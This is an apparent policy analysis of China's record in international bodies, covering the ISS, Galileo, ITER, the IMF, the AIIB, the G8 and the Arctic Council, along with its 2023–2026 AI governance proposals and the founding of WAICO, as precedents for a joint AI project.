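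China was already shut out of the ISS, and the station was nearly finished, when the Wolf Amendment passed. The amendment mainly made that decision harder to reverse. China-US Focus' *US-China Space Cooperation* (2011) pointed out that the clause went against President Obama's policy of expanding cooperation in space but passed because the government needed the budget. Congress has kept renewing it, even though Wolf left office in 2015. A Chinese official invited to join an American technical project would therefore have to consider whether Congress would keep funding it.

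### Whether exclusion produced Tiangong

China was planning a space station long before Washington turned it away. According to *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (Zhao, 2021), the rocket engineer Ren Xinmin argued at a symposium in July 1985 that China must have a station as a symbol of true global power. Two years later, a committee of space experts reached a similar conclusion. On September 21, 1992, the Politburo's Standing Committee approved a crewed program with a station as its goal, about a year before Russia's entry turned the American project into the ISS. The government approved construction of the station in September 2010, seven months before the Wolf Amendment.

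Support for China's capsule was less certain than these dates suggest. *A Place for One's Mat* (Kulacki and Lewis, 2009) traces the arguments through Chinese histories, which record much disagreement even though officials vetted them. Opponents said that repeating what the superpowers had done decades earlier would be politically meaningless, and that a country where many people lacked basic necessities had better uses for the money. Premier Li Peng reportedly would not call the program wise, only "a decision that must be made". The last serious attempt to cancel it came in 1997, when the capsule was 18 months late.

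An invitation to the ISS in those years might have helped the opponents by offering a cheaper way to get Chinese astronauts into orbit. The opposition faded after the capsule's first successful test flight in November 1999. When Luo and Li asked for a place several years later, they probably wanted it in addition to China's own station, not instead of it. The Congressional Research Service reported in 2008 that Chinese engineers had designed the capsule so that it could dock with the ISS if politics ever allowed.

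So exclusion mostly confirmed a plan China already had, but it changed China's partners. China launched the core of Tiangong on April 29, 2021 (Xinhua, 2021), and finished the basic station late the next year. China decides who may fly there. It has accepted experiments from other countries through the United Nations and agreed in 2025 to train Pakistani astronauts.

Kulacki and Lewis took the title of their study from a phrase Chinese engineers use for their motive, "a place for one's mat", which is close to the English "a seat at the table". They believed that China wanted to qualify for the club of space powers and would probably follow its rules if it helped make them, and that the other members could "move over a bit". The ISS members did not make room for China, and a country that wanted recognition as a space power could get it by building its own station.

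There are now rival plans for the Moon as well. In March 2021 the Chinese and Russian space agencies agreed to build a research base there, and they hope to have a basic version near the south pole by about 2035. More than a dozen countries have joined or signed up to take part in some way. The project runs parallel to the American lunar program, whose partners sign principles called the Artemis Accords. Russia could probably have had a small part in the American program, but the head of its space agency complained in 2020 that the planned station in lunar orbit was too centered on the United States. Russia had been a leading partner in the ISS, and its reluctance to accept a lesser role did not stem from a century of humiliation like China's.

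### Galileo

Europe began Galileo to avoid depending on GPS, the navigation system run by the US military. Washington tried to talk the Europeans out of it. China wanted the same independence and had money to invest, and relations between Washington and several European capitals were at a low point after the invasion of Iraq. Formal talks between the EU and China began on March 28, 2003, and produced a draft agreement within six months. Loyola de Palacio, the European commissioner responsible, spoke of a stake of about €200 million and a place for China in the Galileo Joint Undertaking, the body then managing the project, according to Times Higher Education's *GALILEO* (2003).

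The two sides signed the agreement on October 30, 2003. Its text, in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Co-operation Agreement On a Civil Global Navigation Satellite System (GNSS)* (2007), is friendly in tone but gives China little control. China would be a partner "in accordance with the procedures and rules governing the management of GALILEO", which Europe had already written. A joint steering committee could oversee their cooperation and make recommendations, but it had no power over Galileo itself. China would need permission from Galileo's security authority before exporting certain sensitive items to other countries.

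The deal left out the most valuable part of Galileo, the Public Regulated Service. This is an encrypted signal that European governments reserve for users such as police and armed forces, and it is harder to jam than the open signals. China would have needed a separate agreement to get access to this signal, the system's security features and its critical controls, and the two sides never made one. Anyone with a receiver would be able to use the open signals for free, whether or not their government had invested, so China was paying for industrial contracts, experience and a seat.

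By July 2005 China had committed €200 million to Galileo, about 6 percent of the project's estimated €3.5 billion cost. Taipei Times (2005) reported that €70 million of China's money would go to applications, and that early contracts covered a land transport system and equipment for fishing vessels. The European commissioner Jacques Barrot still wanted China to be fully represented, according to Space Daily's *China Urged To Take Full Part In Europe's Galileo Space Project* (2005). But the following April, Luo said that China's role was in applications, not in building the satellites.

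China also lost its place in management when the Joint Undertaking closed at the end of 2006, because the EU agency that replaced it had no seat for China. A plan for private companies to finance much of Galileo collapsed in 2007, and the EU decided to pay for the system itself, which removed much of the need for Chinese money. Europe had also repaired its relations with Washington by then, as *E.U.-China Partnership on the Galileo Satellite System* observed, and China was building a more capable system of its own. The British government's copy of the 2003 agreement was still marked "not in force" in August 2007.

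Europe would probably have protected Galileo from any outsider. In June 2018, while Britain was still an EU member but preparing to leave, the project shut British companies out of its next contracts, according to *UK says shut out of EU's Galileo sat-nav contracts* (2018). A British minister called the decision "completely unacceptable". If Europe could exclude a close ally that had helped build Galileo, it didn't need a reason specific to China to exclude China, though mistrust of China certainly made it easier.

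China then chose the frequency that Galileo planned to use for its secure signal for its own system, BeiDou, also known at the time as Compass. The two signals could coexist in peacetime. The Christian Science Monitor's *China asserts itself in GPS turf war* (2009) explained that in a war, European forces could not jam the Chinese signal to deny it to an enemy without also jamming their own. In the same article, the analyst Eric Hagt wondered whether this was "payback for being booted out of Galileo". Brian Weeden, a former US Air Force officer, took a similar view in Inside GNSS's *Brussels View* and said China did not recover easily from slights.

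Revenge is probably not the whole explanation. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and filed for frequencies for a larger system the same year, three years before the Galileo deal. The 2003 agreement praised how advanced BeiDou was. China launched the first satellite of the new generation in April 2007, just before its claim to the frequencies would have expired. But Luo had described China's plans in 2006 as regional, not global, so disappointment with Galileo may have made Beijing more ambitious, or at least more hurried. This is better evidence that exclusion sped up a Chinese program than anything in the history of Tiangong.

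China completed BeiDou's global network in mid-2020, before Galileo had its full set of satellites. China now has its own encrypted signal, after being refused access to Galileo's, and can offer other governments a navigation system that neither the US nor the EU controls.

Of these cases, Galileo comes closest to a junior membership that China tried and then left, although it left in large part because of European pressure. Chinese leaders accepted inferior terms at the start with no public sign of resentment. They lost interest when the terms got worse and they had a better alternative. China could accept a minor role in Galileo because it never stopped working on BeiDou.

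### Why ITER could offer equal terms

ITER is meant to show that fusion, the process that powers the Sun, can produce more energy than it takes to heat the fuel. Europe, Japan, the Soviet Union and the United States started designing it in the 1980s. The United States withdrew in 1999 because of the cost, according to Physics World's *US rejoins ITER negotiations* (2003). That left the others to fund the $5 billion reactor without it.

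China and the United States joined the ITER negotiations at the same meeting, in St. Petersburg in February 2003. Canada, France, Spain and Japan were still competing to host the reactor, according to the joint statement from ITER (2003). China offered to cover about 10 percent of the budget, the same share as the United States, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *USA and China join ITER international cooperation* (2003). China joined too late to have a say in the basic design, but it helped negotiate who would pay, who would build what and how the members would vote. When the choice of site narrowed to France or Japan, China and Russia backed France, while the United States and South Korea backed Japan. France won in June 2005.

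China, the EU, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed the ITER treaty in Paris on November 21, 2006. Europe contributes 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members contribute 9.1 percent each, according to ITER. About nine-tenths of these contributions come as components that each member makes at home, so most of China's contribution goes to Chinese factories and laboratories.

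The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) requires unanimity for the most important decisions, including the choice of director-general, the total budget, changes in cost shares and the admission of new members. On other questions, the members try to reach consensus and, if that fails, cast votes weighted by contribution. Europe therefore has the largest vote, but China's probably carries as much weight as America's, and either country can block a change to the treaty.

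An ITER member that invents something during the project must license it royalty-free to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, it must offer them a license on terms at least as good as those it gives anyone else. The rules are weaker for trade secrets that companies bring to the project. A member must make these available to the ITER organization for building and repairing the reactor, but need only use its "best efforts" to license them to other members or sell those members the finished parts. No member has to transfer anything that its own export laws forbid.

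| | China in Galileo, 2003 | China in ITER, 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | €200 million pledged, about 6 percent of the estimated cost | 9.1 percent of construction, mostly in components |
| Voice | A place in a temporary management body | A permanent council seat and a veto on major decisions |
| What stayed closed | The secure signal and critical controls | Some trade secrets and anything export laws forbid |
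| Duties on China alone | Foreign approval for some sensitive exports | None |
| Way out | Three months' notice | Only after ten years, and still owing its construction share |

ITER's members did not all get identical terms. To compensate Japan for losing the site, Europe promised to support a Japanese director-general and to give Japanese suppliers work worth about 10 percent of the construction cost, according to the European Commission. The treaty also lets the council set conditions for later entrants, so China, as a council member, would help set the terms for any country that wanted to join now.

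China could join ITER on equal terms largely because the project needed members. The existing partners wanted money and industrial capacity, and a Chinese official said they had welcomed China mainly for its achievements in fusion research (The Electricity Forum's *China a major contributor to global nuclear-fusion reactor*). The United States was rejoining after withdrawing, so it could not easily demand a higher rank than China.

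The state of the technology also made cooperation easier. Governments had declassified most research on the kind of fusion ITER studies in the late 1950s, and a commercial power station was still decades away. No member expected to gain a military or economic lead from ITER within a few years, so members gave up little by sharing the results.

ITER also did not depend on one government's goodwill. In late 2007 Congress approved only about $11 million of the $160 million requested for the following year's American payment. Work continued because the other six members were still paying and the United States had no control over their contributions. The Wolf Amendment has not affected the project because the Department of Energy handles American participation.

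ITER has been slow and expensive, and full research operation is not due until the mid-2030s. China has used the time well. *China To Build Its Own Fusion Reactor* (Lanfranco, 2005) reports that China announced its own reactor within days of the decision on ITER's site. China has since learned to make ITER's superconducting cables and magnets, and a Chinese-led consortium is installing the reactor's core. ITER's chief scientist, Alain Bécoulet, told Xinhua in July 2026 that the Chinese team had exceeded expectations on time and cost. Xinhua is a state news agency and was looking for praise, but Bécoulet's plans also show how much China has progressed.

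He called BEST, a smaller reactor that China is building in Hefei, almost a technical twin of ITER, and said that his organization would help bring it into service to practice for its own start. EUROfusion, the European research consortium, has worked with the Chinese institute on a research plan for BEST, which should produce its first plasma in 2027. Workers had finished more than half of the assembly by October 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'artificial sun' hits new milestone with research campus delivered for use* (2026), and China hopes to generate electricity there by 2030. But China has been secretive about another large fusion site it is building in the southwest, which few outsiders knew of until researchers found it in satellite images, according to Deccan Herald's *Clean, limitless energy exists*.

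### Secrets, votes and building alone

China signed both the Galileo and ITER agreements knowing that its partners would keep some technology back, which suggests it can accept such limits if what it does get is valuable enough. In ITER, China got access to most of what a country needs to know to build a fusion reactor. In Galileo, it got mostly contracts for applications, and no access to the signal it most wanted. A joint frontier AI project would be harder to divide in this way, because the models and training methods that members would most want to protect are also the main reason to join.

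China's voice in management depended on when it joined and on who could change the rules afterward. It joined ITER while the terms were still being negotiated, and got a veto in a treaty that cannot be amended without its consent. Its place in Galileo was in a body that Europe could close, and later did. The size of its contribution mattered less, since its 9 percent share of ITER was not much larger than its 6 percent share of Galileo.

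China kept its own programs when it joined international ones. It worked on BeiDou throughout the Galileo partnership and built its own fusion reactors while supplying parts for ITER. A US-led project that expected China to stop independent work in exchange for membership would ask for something neither Galileo nor ITER required.

Exclusion did not stop China either, though China took a long time to catch up. It completed Tiangong thirty years after the Politburo approved the program, and BeiDou's global network twenty years after launching the system's first satellite. If American policymakers only wanted to stay ahead for a while, they could reasonably count those years as a success. But Washington now has no say in how China runs Tiangong, and a place on the ISS would be worth much less to China than in 2007 because it has its own station.

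## China's limited seats in economic bodies and the bank it founded

China built its own space station after the United States kept it off the international one. In finance, it founded its own bank while already a member of the institutions the bank would compete with. In 1980 the People's Republic took over China's seats in the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments that cannot pay their foreign bills, and the World Bank, which lends for development. China's voting share in both has grown far more slowly than its economy, but it has remained a member. Since 2005 it has also taken guest or observer seats in several other bodies, and has minded this limited status much more in some than in others.

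### Votes and vetoes at the IMF

Each IMF member pays in a sum called its quota, which largely determines its votes and how much it may borrow. A formula based mainly on the size and openness of each economy guides the quotas, but governments bargain over the final numbers. The IMF measures quotas in special drawing rights (SDRs), its own unit of account, worth about $1.38 each in early 2015. A member gets one vote for every 100,000 SDRs of quota, plus the same number of "basic votes" as every other member.

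China's IMF quota is about 30.5 billion SDRs, or 6.39 percent of the total, which gives it about 305,000 votes. Because basic votes favor small countries, its share of all votes is slightly lower, at 6.08 percent. The United States has about 16.5 percent of the votes.

The IMF approves individual loans by a simple majority, so no country can veto one. Larger decisions need 85 percent of all votes. According to the IMF, these include amending its founding articles, issuing new SDRs and expelling a member. Changing quotas also requires 85 percent. The United States is the only country with enough votes to block these decisions alone. China could not block them even with Brazil, India and Russia, since the four together hold only about 14 percent of the quotas.

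### Five years' wait for a larger share

In December 2010 IMF members agreed to double total quotas and shift about 6 percent of them to emerging economies. Chen (2015) reported in *IMF reform 'set to raise renminbi's global profile'* that China's quota share would rise from 3.996 to 6.394 percent, moving it from sixth place to third. Its share of the votes would rise from 3.8 to about 6 percent. By 2013 China produced nearly 13 percent of the world's output, so even the larger share would have been well below its economic weight. The United States' quota share would fall only slightly, from 17.69 to 17.40 percent, and it would keep its veto.

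To take effect, the reform needed approval from three-fifths of the members with 85 percent of the votes. By March 2015, 146 governments with 77 percent of the votes had approved it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2015). Approval by the United States, which held 16.75 percent, would have been enough to pass the reform. Without it, the reform could not pass even if every other member approved.

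The US government had promoted the reform, partly to keep China happy, as Asia Times put it. But the Obama administration needed permission from Congress and did not formally ask for it until its budget for 2014. That spring the Senate attached the reform to an aid bill for Ukraine and then took it out again. Some opponents doubted that emerging economies shared the norms of the existing institutions, but many of the objections had little to do with China. Members of Congress disliked IMF lending to the eurozone and preferred to keep American money in a separate crisis fund that could not be used without US consent.

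Congress approved the reform on December 18, 2015, as part of a large spending bill. One condition was that the US Treasury seek to end a rule that had let the IMF lend to Greece despite doubts about its debts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *IMF Quota and Governance Reforms* (2015). China had thus waited five years for its larger vote, partly because of a dispute over lending to Greece. The People's Bank of China welcomed the decision but mentioned the "protracted delay" in *The PBC Welcomes the Ratification by the U.S. Congress*.

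The reform took effect on January 26, 2016, and China has had no increase since. The next review of quotas ended in early 2020 without any change. ECIPE's *The Tragedy of International Organizations in a World Order in Turmoil* argues that Washington blocked a change largely to keep China from gaining influence. In December 2023 the members agreed to raise every quota by half, which would make China pay in more for the same share. According to *Statement by Mr. Pan* (2025), Beijing had consented in writing by April 2025 and was pressing other governments to do the same.

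Congress has again held up the increase, leaving it out of a spending bill in March 2026, as Lawder reported for Reuters. The administration was still seeking approval in October. The next review, which is supposed to reconsider shares, cannot finish until Congress acts, according to Bretton Woods Project's *Spring Meetings 2026 Wrap-up* (2026).

The US veto makes a large correction unlikely in any case. Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) calculate in *A Challenging Imperative* that if the members redistributed all quotas strictly by the current formula, China's share of the votes would rise to 13.84 percent and America's would fall to 13.99 percent, too little to block anything alone. The United States says that any realignment must follow a new formula (Bessent, 2026, *Statement by Mr. Bessent*), but adopting one also takes 85 percent of the votes, so Washington can block any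 formula that would end its veto.

### Why China stayed

China gets a fair amount from the IMF in return for modest obligations. It elects its own director to the 24-member executive board, and since 2011 a Chinese official has usually been one of the deputy managing directors. IMF economists review every member's policies, normally once a year, but these reviews carry few penalties. After the IMF tightened its rules on exchange rates in 2007, over Chinese objections, the IMF completed no review of China for about two years.

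Membership has also brought recognition. In November 2015 the IMF's board agreed to add the renminbi to the basket of currencies that sets the value of the SDR. To qualify, China had opened parts of its bond and currency markets to foreign central banks. The direct financial benefit was small, so China seems to have made a real policy change partly for status. But reformers at China's central bank also wanted more open markets anyway, and could use the IMF's conditions against their opponents at home, much as Zhu Rongji had used the WTO.

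Beijing still treats the IMF as worth defending. In April 2026 Pan Gongsheng, head of the central bank, asked the IMF to "take a clear stand against protectionism" (Jennings, *China presses IMF for quota reform, better surveillance of advanced economies*). The United States wants to use the IMF against Chinese policies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned in October that the IMF must speak up about exchange rates and non-market policies or "risk being sidelined" (*Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions*, 2026). He also called the planned end of World Bank lending to China "an important milestone" (IANS, *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies'*, 2026). China hardly needs those loans and would remain a shareholder without them.

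### Founding the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

Xi Jinping proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) on a visit to Jakarta in October 2013. Asian countries wanted more roads, ports and power lines than the existing banks were financing. China had nearly $4 trillion in foreign reserves and construction companies looking for work abroad. A year later, 21 Asian governments signed a memorandum to set the bank up. South Korea and Australia stayed away after American officials lobbied them.

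The Obama administration publicly said the bank might lend with weak environmental and procurement standards and undercut the World Bank, and it privately urged allies not to join. Britain said on March 12, 2015, that it would join anyway, and an American official complained to the *Financial Times* about its "constant accommodation" of China. Germany, France and Italy followed within a week, and South Korea and Australia applied before the end-of-month deadline for founding members. The United States and Japan have never joined.

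The allies joined because membership cost little, might bring contracts, and let them help negotiate the rules before anyone signed them. The United States offered them nothing for staying out except its approval. WAICO would need to offer similar benefits to become a second AIIB.

Fifty of the 57 founders signed the bank's articles in Beijing that June, and the other seven were waiting for approval at home, according to AJOT's *China to hold some veto powers in new Asian bank*. GTR's *AIIB launches with China behind the wheel* reported that China put up 30.34 percent of the $100 billion capital and India, the next largest shareholder, put up 8.52 percent. Basic votes and a bonus for founders shifted some power to smaller members, leaving China with 26.06 percent of the votes. The Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, pointed out that this was just above the 25 percent needed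 to block the bank's most important decisions.

| | United States at the IMF | China at the AIIB |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes in 2016 | About 16.5 percent | About 26 percent |
| Threshold for major decisions | 85 percent of votes; amendments also need three-fifths of members | 75 percent of votes and two-thirds of members |
| Approving a loan | Simple majority, no veto | Simple majority, no veto |
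| Choosing the head | Simple majority; always a European by custom | Major decision, so China can block |
| Admitting a new member | Simple majority, no veto | Simple majority, no veto |
| Raising capital | Major decision, so the US can block | Major decision, so China can block |

China's position is therefore close to America's, and in one respect stronger. Scott Morris of the Center for Global Development told Russell that no other multilateral development bank formally gives its largest shareholder a veto over the choice of president. The World Bank's president has always been an American, but only by custom. Individual projects need only a majority of the votes cast, according to the South China Morning Post's *Voting rights reflect Beijing's leading role in AIIB*, but China has about a quarter of the votes, so it cannot get a loan approved alone.

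While it was courting Western governments, China said that it would forgo a veto at the AIIB. Its share of the votes gave it one anyway, as tralac's *AIIB nears completion but China's global leader status remains in question* observed. Chinese officials said that the share might shrink as more countries joined. But the most likely way for others to dilute it is a large increase in capital, which China can block. China can therefore use its veto to protect that veto, an arrangement similar to one it had complained about for years.

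Much of the rest also came from older institutions. Natalie Lichtenstein, a former World Bank lawyer, led the legal work on the articles. The rules for leaving the bank or suspending a member are nearly identical to those of the Asian Development Bank, where Japan and the United States are the largest shareholders. One departure was a board of directors that does not live at headquarters. Morris, in a commentary for the Center for Global Development, called this "a laudable innovation". It saves money but leaves managers with less day-to-day supervision.

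The AIIB opened on January 16, 2016, and relied heavily on other lenders at first. It signed a co-financing agreement with the World Bank that April. In June it approved its first four loans, worth $509 million, and co-financed three of them with the World Bank, the Asian Development Bank and the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development. The World Bank's environmental and procurement rules applied to projects it shared with the AIIB. Working with established lenders gave a new bank with few staff some credibility, and made the American warnings about its standards look exaggerated.

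Sharing projects did not settle who really controls the bank. In 2022 the AIIB suspended its business with Russia and Belarus after the invasion of Ukraine, although Russia is one of its largest shareholders and a close partner of China. The AIIB borrows on world markets, so it has reasons to look independent of Beijing. In 2023 its Canadian communications chief resigned and alleged that Communist Party members dominated it. The bank denied this, and Canada froze its participation in the bank.

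### Whether Congress caused the AIIB

Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, blamed Congress in 2015 for pushing China toward its own bank, the AIIB. The Congressional Research Service noted that December that supporters of the IMF reform had similarly argued it was better to embed rising countries in the IMF than to risk alternatives to it. By then, the AIIB's founders had already signed its articles.

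The dates only partly fit this account. By the time Xi spoke in Jakarta, the reform was a year past its original target date, so Chinese leaders had reason to be impatient. But a Chinese research center had suggested an Asian infrastructure bank in 2009, before the members had even agreed on the reform. The reform also concerned the IMF, which does not fund infrastructure projects, and a 6 percent vote there would not have given China a leading role in a development bank. China's smaller vote in the Asian Development Bank, whose presidents have all been Japanese, is a more obvious grievance.

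China did help to found something closer to a rival IMF. In July 2014 it agreed with Brazil, India, Russia and South Africa to create a $100 billion reserve fund for members short of foreign currency. A member could draw only 30 percent of its allowance unless it also had a lending program with the IMF. China's acceptance of this condition suggests that frustration with the IMF was not driving it out. China seems to have wanted the IMF to keep policing borrowers because it was the member most likely to be the fund's main creditor.

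China would probably have founded the AIIB even if Congress had approved the reform in 2011. The delay had more effect on how other governments responded. American officials were asking allies to stay with the existing institutions while Congress refused to give China a larger role in them, and the allies could see the contradiction.

### Guests of the G8

China had an even lower rank in the meetings of the G8, the club of seven rich democracies plus Russia. Britain invited China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa to the 2005 Gleneagles summit for talks on energy and climate. Germany made the arrangement more formal at Heiligendamm in 2007 by starting a two-year dialogue. Gnath's *Beyond Heiligendamm* says the dialogue was meant to be more structured "without enlarging the G-8 itself". The G8 Research Group at the University of Toronto also noted that nobody was proposing a G13.

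The five could talk to the G8 leaders but had no part in setting the agenda or drafting the G8's own statements. At Japan's summit in 2008, President Hu Jintao noticed that the hosts treated G8 leaders and guests differently, according to two people who attended. One of them said the guests' lodges were "quite some way away" from the better sites (Zhou, in *China's long journey to centre stage at G20 summit*). This small anecdote comes from anonymous sources speaking years later, but it is consistent with the public record. Before the 2009 summit in Italy, Vice Foreign Minister He Yafei said the G8 was "not representative enough" and that the G20 was better equipped for the financial crisis (China Daily, 2009).

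The G20 brings together the largest rich and developing economies. It began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers, and China was a member from the start. When President George W. Bush called its leaders to Washington in November 2008, China had just announced a stimulus of 4 trillion yuan, and Hu attended with the same standing as the other leaders. The leaders made the G20 their main economic forum the following year, and the G8's dialogue with the five faded. By 2014 the G20 had become central to China's role in global economic governance, according to GIGA, a German research institute.

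China put up with the G8 meetings for four years, until it had something better. It is unclear whether full membership would have satisfied it, because Beijing saw itself as a developing, socialist country that did not belong in a club of rich and mostly capitalist ones. Full membership might also have brought pressure to take on a rich country's duties, especially on climate. A higher rank would therefore have met only part of China's objection, which was also to the club itself.

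### Seats in energy and the Arctic

Oil-importing countries founded the International Energy Agency (IEA) after the 1973 oil embargo. China, Indonesia and Thailand became its first association countries in November 2015. China gained access to data, training and many of the agency's meetings, but it has no vote. Full members must belong to the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. They must also hold oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and take part when the agency organizes a joint response to a shortage.

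China has neither obligation and publishes little about the size of its reserves. In 2021 it auctioned some of its oil on its own schedule. Association therefore suits it rather well, since full membership would require it to disclose its stocks and share them in an emergency. India, which is also outside the OECD, asked for full membership in 2023, and the members opened talks a few months later. So they may be willing to relax their rule on OECD membership for a friendly country, but China has not publicly asked them to.

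China had to meet a more explicit condition to become an observer on the Arctic Council. The council's members are the eight countries with Arctic territory, including the United States and Russia, and they decide by consensus. They admitted China in May 2013, after putting off its application twice. Under rules from 2011, every observer must recognize the Arctic states' "sovereignty, sovereign rights and jurisdiction" in the region and accept that the law of the sea applies there. Observers may attend meetings and join in technical work, but they usually speak only after the members and face periodic reviews of their status.

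China has no territory in the Arctic, so it gave up no claim of its own, but it did give up some room to argue that the region belongs to all of humanity, as a retired Chinese admiral had said in 2010. Beijing could easily endorse the principle of sovereignty, because it normally insists on it strongly. In return, it got a recognized place in a region where it wants shipping routes, minerals and research stations. In 2018 a Chinese government policy paper called China a "near-Arctic state", a label Chinese officials and scholars had used for several years. The Arctic Council does not recognize the category, and the American secretary of state rejected it in 2019.

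| Seat | What China gained | What it gave up | Its alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| G8 guest, 2005 to 2009 | Regular talks with G8 leaders | Some prestige | The G20, as an equal |
| IEA associate, since 2015 | Data, training and meetings | Almost nothing | Its own oil reserves and diplomacy |
| Arctic Council observer, since 2013 | Meetings and technical work | Room to dispute the Arctic states' authority | Separate deals, mainly with Russia |

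China probably found observer status in the Arctic Council easier to accept because other major economies held it too. Japan, South Korea, India, Italy and Singapore became observers on the same day, and Britain, France and Germany already were. The EU also applied but was not admitted because of a dispute with Canada over seal products. China's rank was based on geography, and the same rule made several G7 members observers. At the G8, by contrast, China ranked below Italy and Canada, although its economy was already larger than either of theirs.

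The subject also mattered, because China accepted a lesser seat most easily where the members were not trying to change how it behaved at home. The Arctic Council mostly deals with other countries' territory, and the IEA cannot tell an associate what to do with its oil. G8 leaders, by contrast, wanted to discuss Chinese emissions and the world economy, on which China's policies had a large effect.

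## Beijing's proposals for governing AI and the organization it founded

China accepted lesser status in several economic bodies, but it tried to shape the rules for AI from early on. It issued a declaration on AI governance in October 2023 and an action plan in July 2025, then founded a treaty organization, WAICO, in July 2026. The declaration, the plan and WAICO's founding treaty are the best public record of what Beijing wants from an AI body, although its diplomats wrote them partly to win over other governments.

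### The 2023 Initiative and the 2025 Action Plan

Xi Jinping launched the Global AI Governance Initiative on October 18, 2023, at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before, and China used the initiative to oppose "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain.

Three other phrases would embarrass a Chinese government that later took a junior seat:

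- All countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". A US-led body that admitted only democracies would fail this test.
- There should be "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules for all countries". Extra duties for China alone, like those in its WTO protocol, would conflict with this.
- China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries' AI development. Amodei's entente fits this description almost exactly.

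China could still join a US-led body without contradicting the Initiative, even if Americans had drafted the rules and chaired the meetings, as long as the same duties applied to every member and the body did not restrict anyone's chips. The Initiative's call for equal rules does not require equal votes, and it objects only to exclusive groups that hold other countries back.

The Initiative also isn't binding. China accepted unequal terms at the WTO after professing the equality of states for almost half a century, so these phrases would probably make a junior seat harder to defend in public but not rule it out.

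China's requests on safety were fairly conventional. It wanted AI to remain under human control, developers to make their systems more predictable, and testing to be based on the level of risk. It did not propose an international inspector. China also wanted countries supplying AI abroad to respect "other countries' national sovereignty", a phrase quoted in The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

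Premier Li Qiang presented the Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai on July 26, 2025, and proposed WAICO in the same speech. The plan has thirteen points and is less combative than the Initiative. Much of it concerns data centers, energy, technical standards and help for developing countries. Li was blunter in the speech, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

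| | 2023 Initiative | 2025 Action Plan | 2026 WAICO agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality of states | Equal rights and equal rules | Respect for sovereignty; fairness and inclusiveness | Sovereign equality and mutual respect |
| Role of the UN | Talks within the UN on a new AI institution | The UN as "main channel" | Follows the UN Charter but sits outside the UN |
| Access to technology | Against monopolies; for open-source sharing | Fewer technical barriers; shared infrastructure | Wider access to AI technology and services |
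| Safety | Human control; tests by level of risk | Risk assessment; sharing information on threats | "Beneficial, safe and fair" AI |
| Exclusive groups | Opposes those that obstruct others | Open cooperation | Members may work with anyone else |

China changed its approach to the UN over these three years. In 2023 it supported talks within the UN on creating an international institution for AI, but the organization it later founded operates outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Chinese officials called the proposed body a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*.

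UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. This gave WAICO some of the UN's prestige without placing it under UN supervision. Having founded an organization outside the UN, Beijing could hardly reject a US-led body just for being outside it too.

### How WAICO works

Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of the other founding countries signed the agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. The agreement creates an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reported that Kazakhstan had published a draft on a government website and invited public comments until July 15. That was one day before the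 signing, which left little time for comments to change the text.

The organization has only two organs, a decision-making Council and a Secretariat, according to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. The Council elects its chair at an annual meeting, "with due regard to equitable geographical distribution", but the agreement does not define the chair's powers. The Council can set up working groups and admit any non-member state as an observer, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

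Article 7 requires two-thirds of all members to be present for a decision. Members first try to reach consensus, and if every effort fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting. Votes are not weighted by money or computing power.

For example, if all 38 countries that have signed become full members, a meeting will need 26 of them present. If exactly 26 attend and vote, 18 can pass a decision, which is fewer than half of the membership. If all 38 vote, it takes 26 to pass a decision and 13 to block one, so China would need 12 allies to block a decision. At the AIIB, it can block major decisions alone.

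China gave itself surprisingly little formal power in WAICO, an organization it started. One likely reason is that WAICO doesn't decide much that could hurt China. Another is that members are supposed to seek consensus first, and a small country that depends on Chinese technology would probably hesitate to force a vote against China.

Xinhua listed three areas of work a few days after the signing:

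- Helping developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and technical cooperation.
- Matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and encouraging shared open-source projects.
- Supporting the UN's role, including its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement on digital cooperation.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a body of post-Soviet communications agencies, also lists harmonizing technical standards as part of the organization's work. Orda.kz reports that this work covers only civilian AI.

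None of these accounts mentions a power to test, license or inspect frontier models. Xinhua wrote that joining would not bring "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development. WAICO would therefore probably impose no new obligations on China's most advanced AI companies, or on American companies even if the United States joined. Military AI, which worries the two governments most, is outside WAICO's scope.

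Who will pay for WAICO is less clear. Xinhua's summary of the agreement covers its purposes, principles, functions, structure, voting and membership, but not WAICO's budget. As host, China will probably pay much of the cost, which could give it more influence than its single vote would.

Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reported that China's legislature approved the decision to ratify the agreement on November 6, less than four months after the signing. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify and would push for WAICO to become fully operational, according to Xinhua, but gave no date. The Next Web had reported in August that the organization already had a secretariat in Shanghai, so WAICO has at least an office but has not begun much of its work.

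### Who joined and who stayed away

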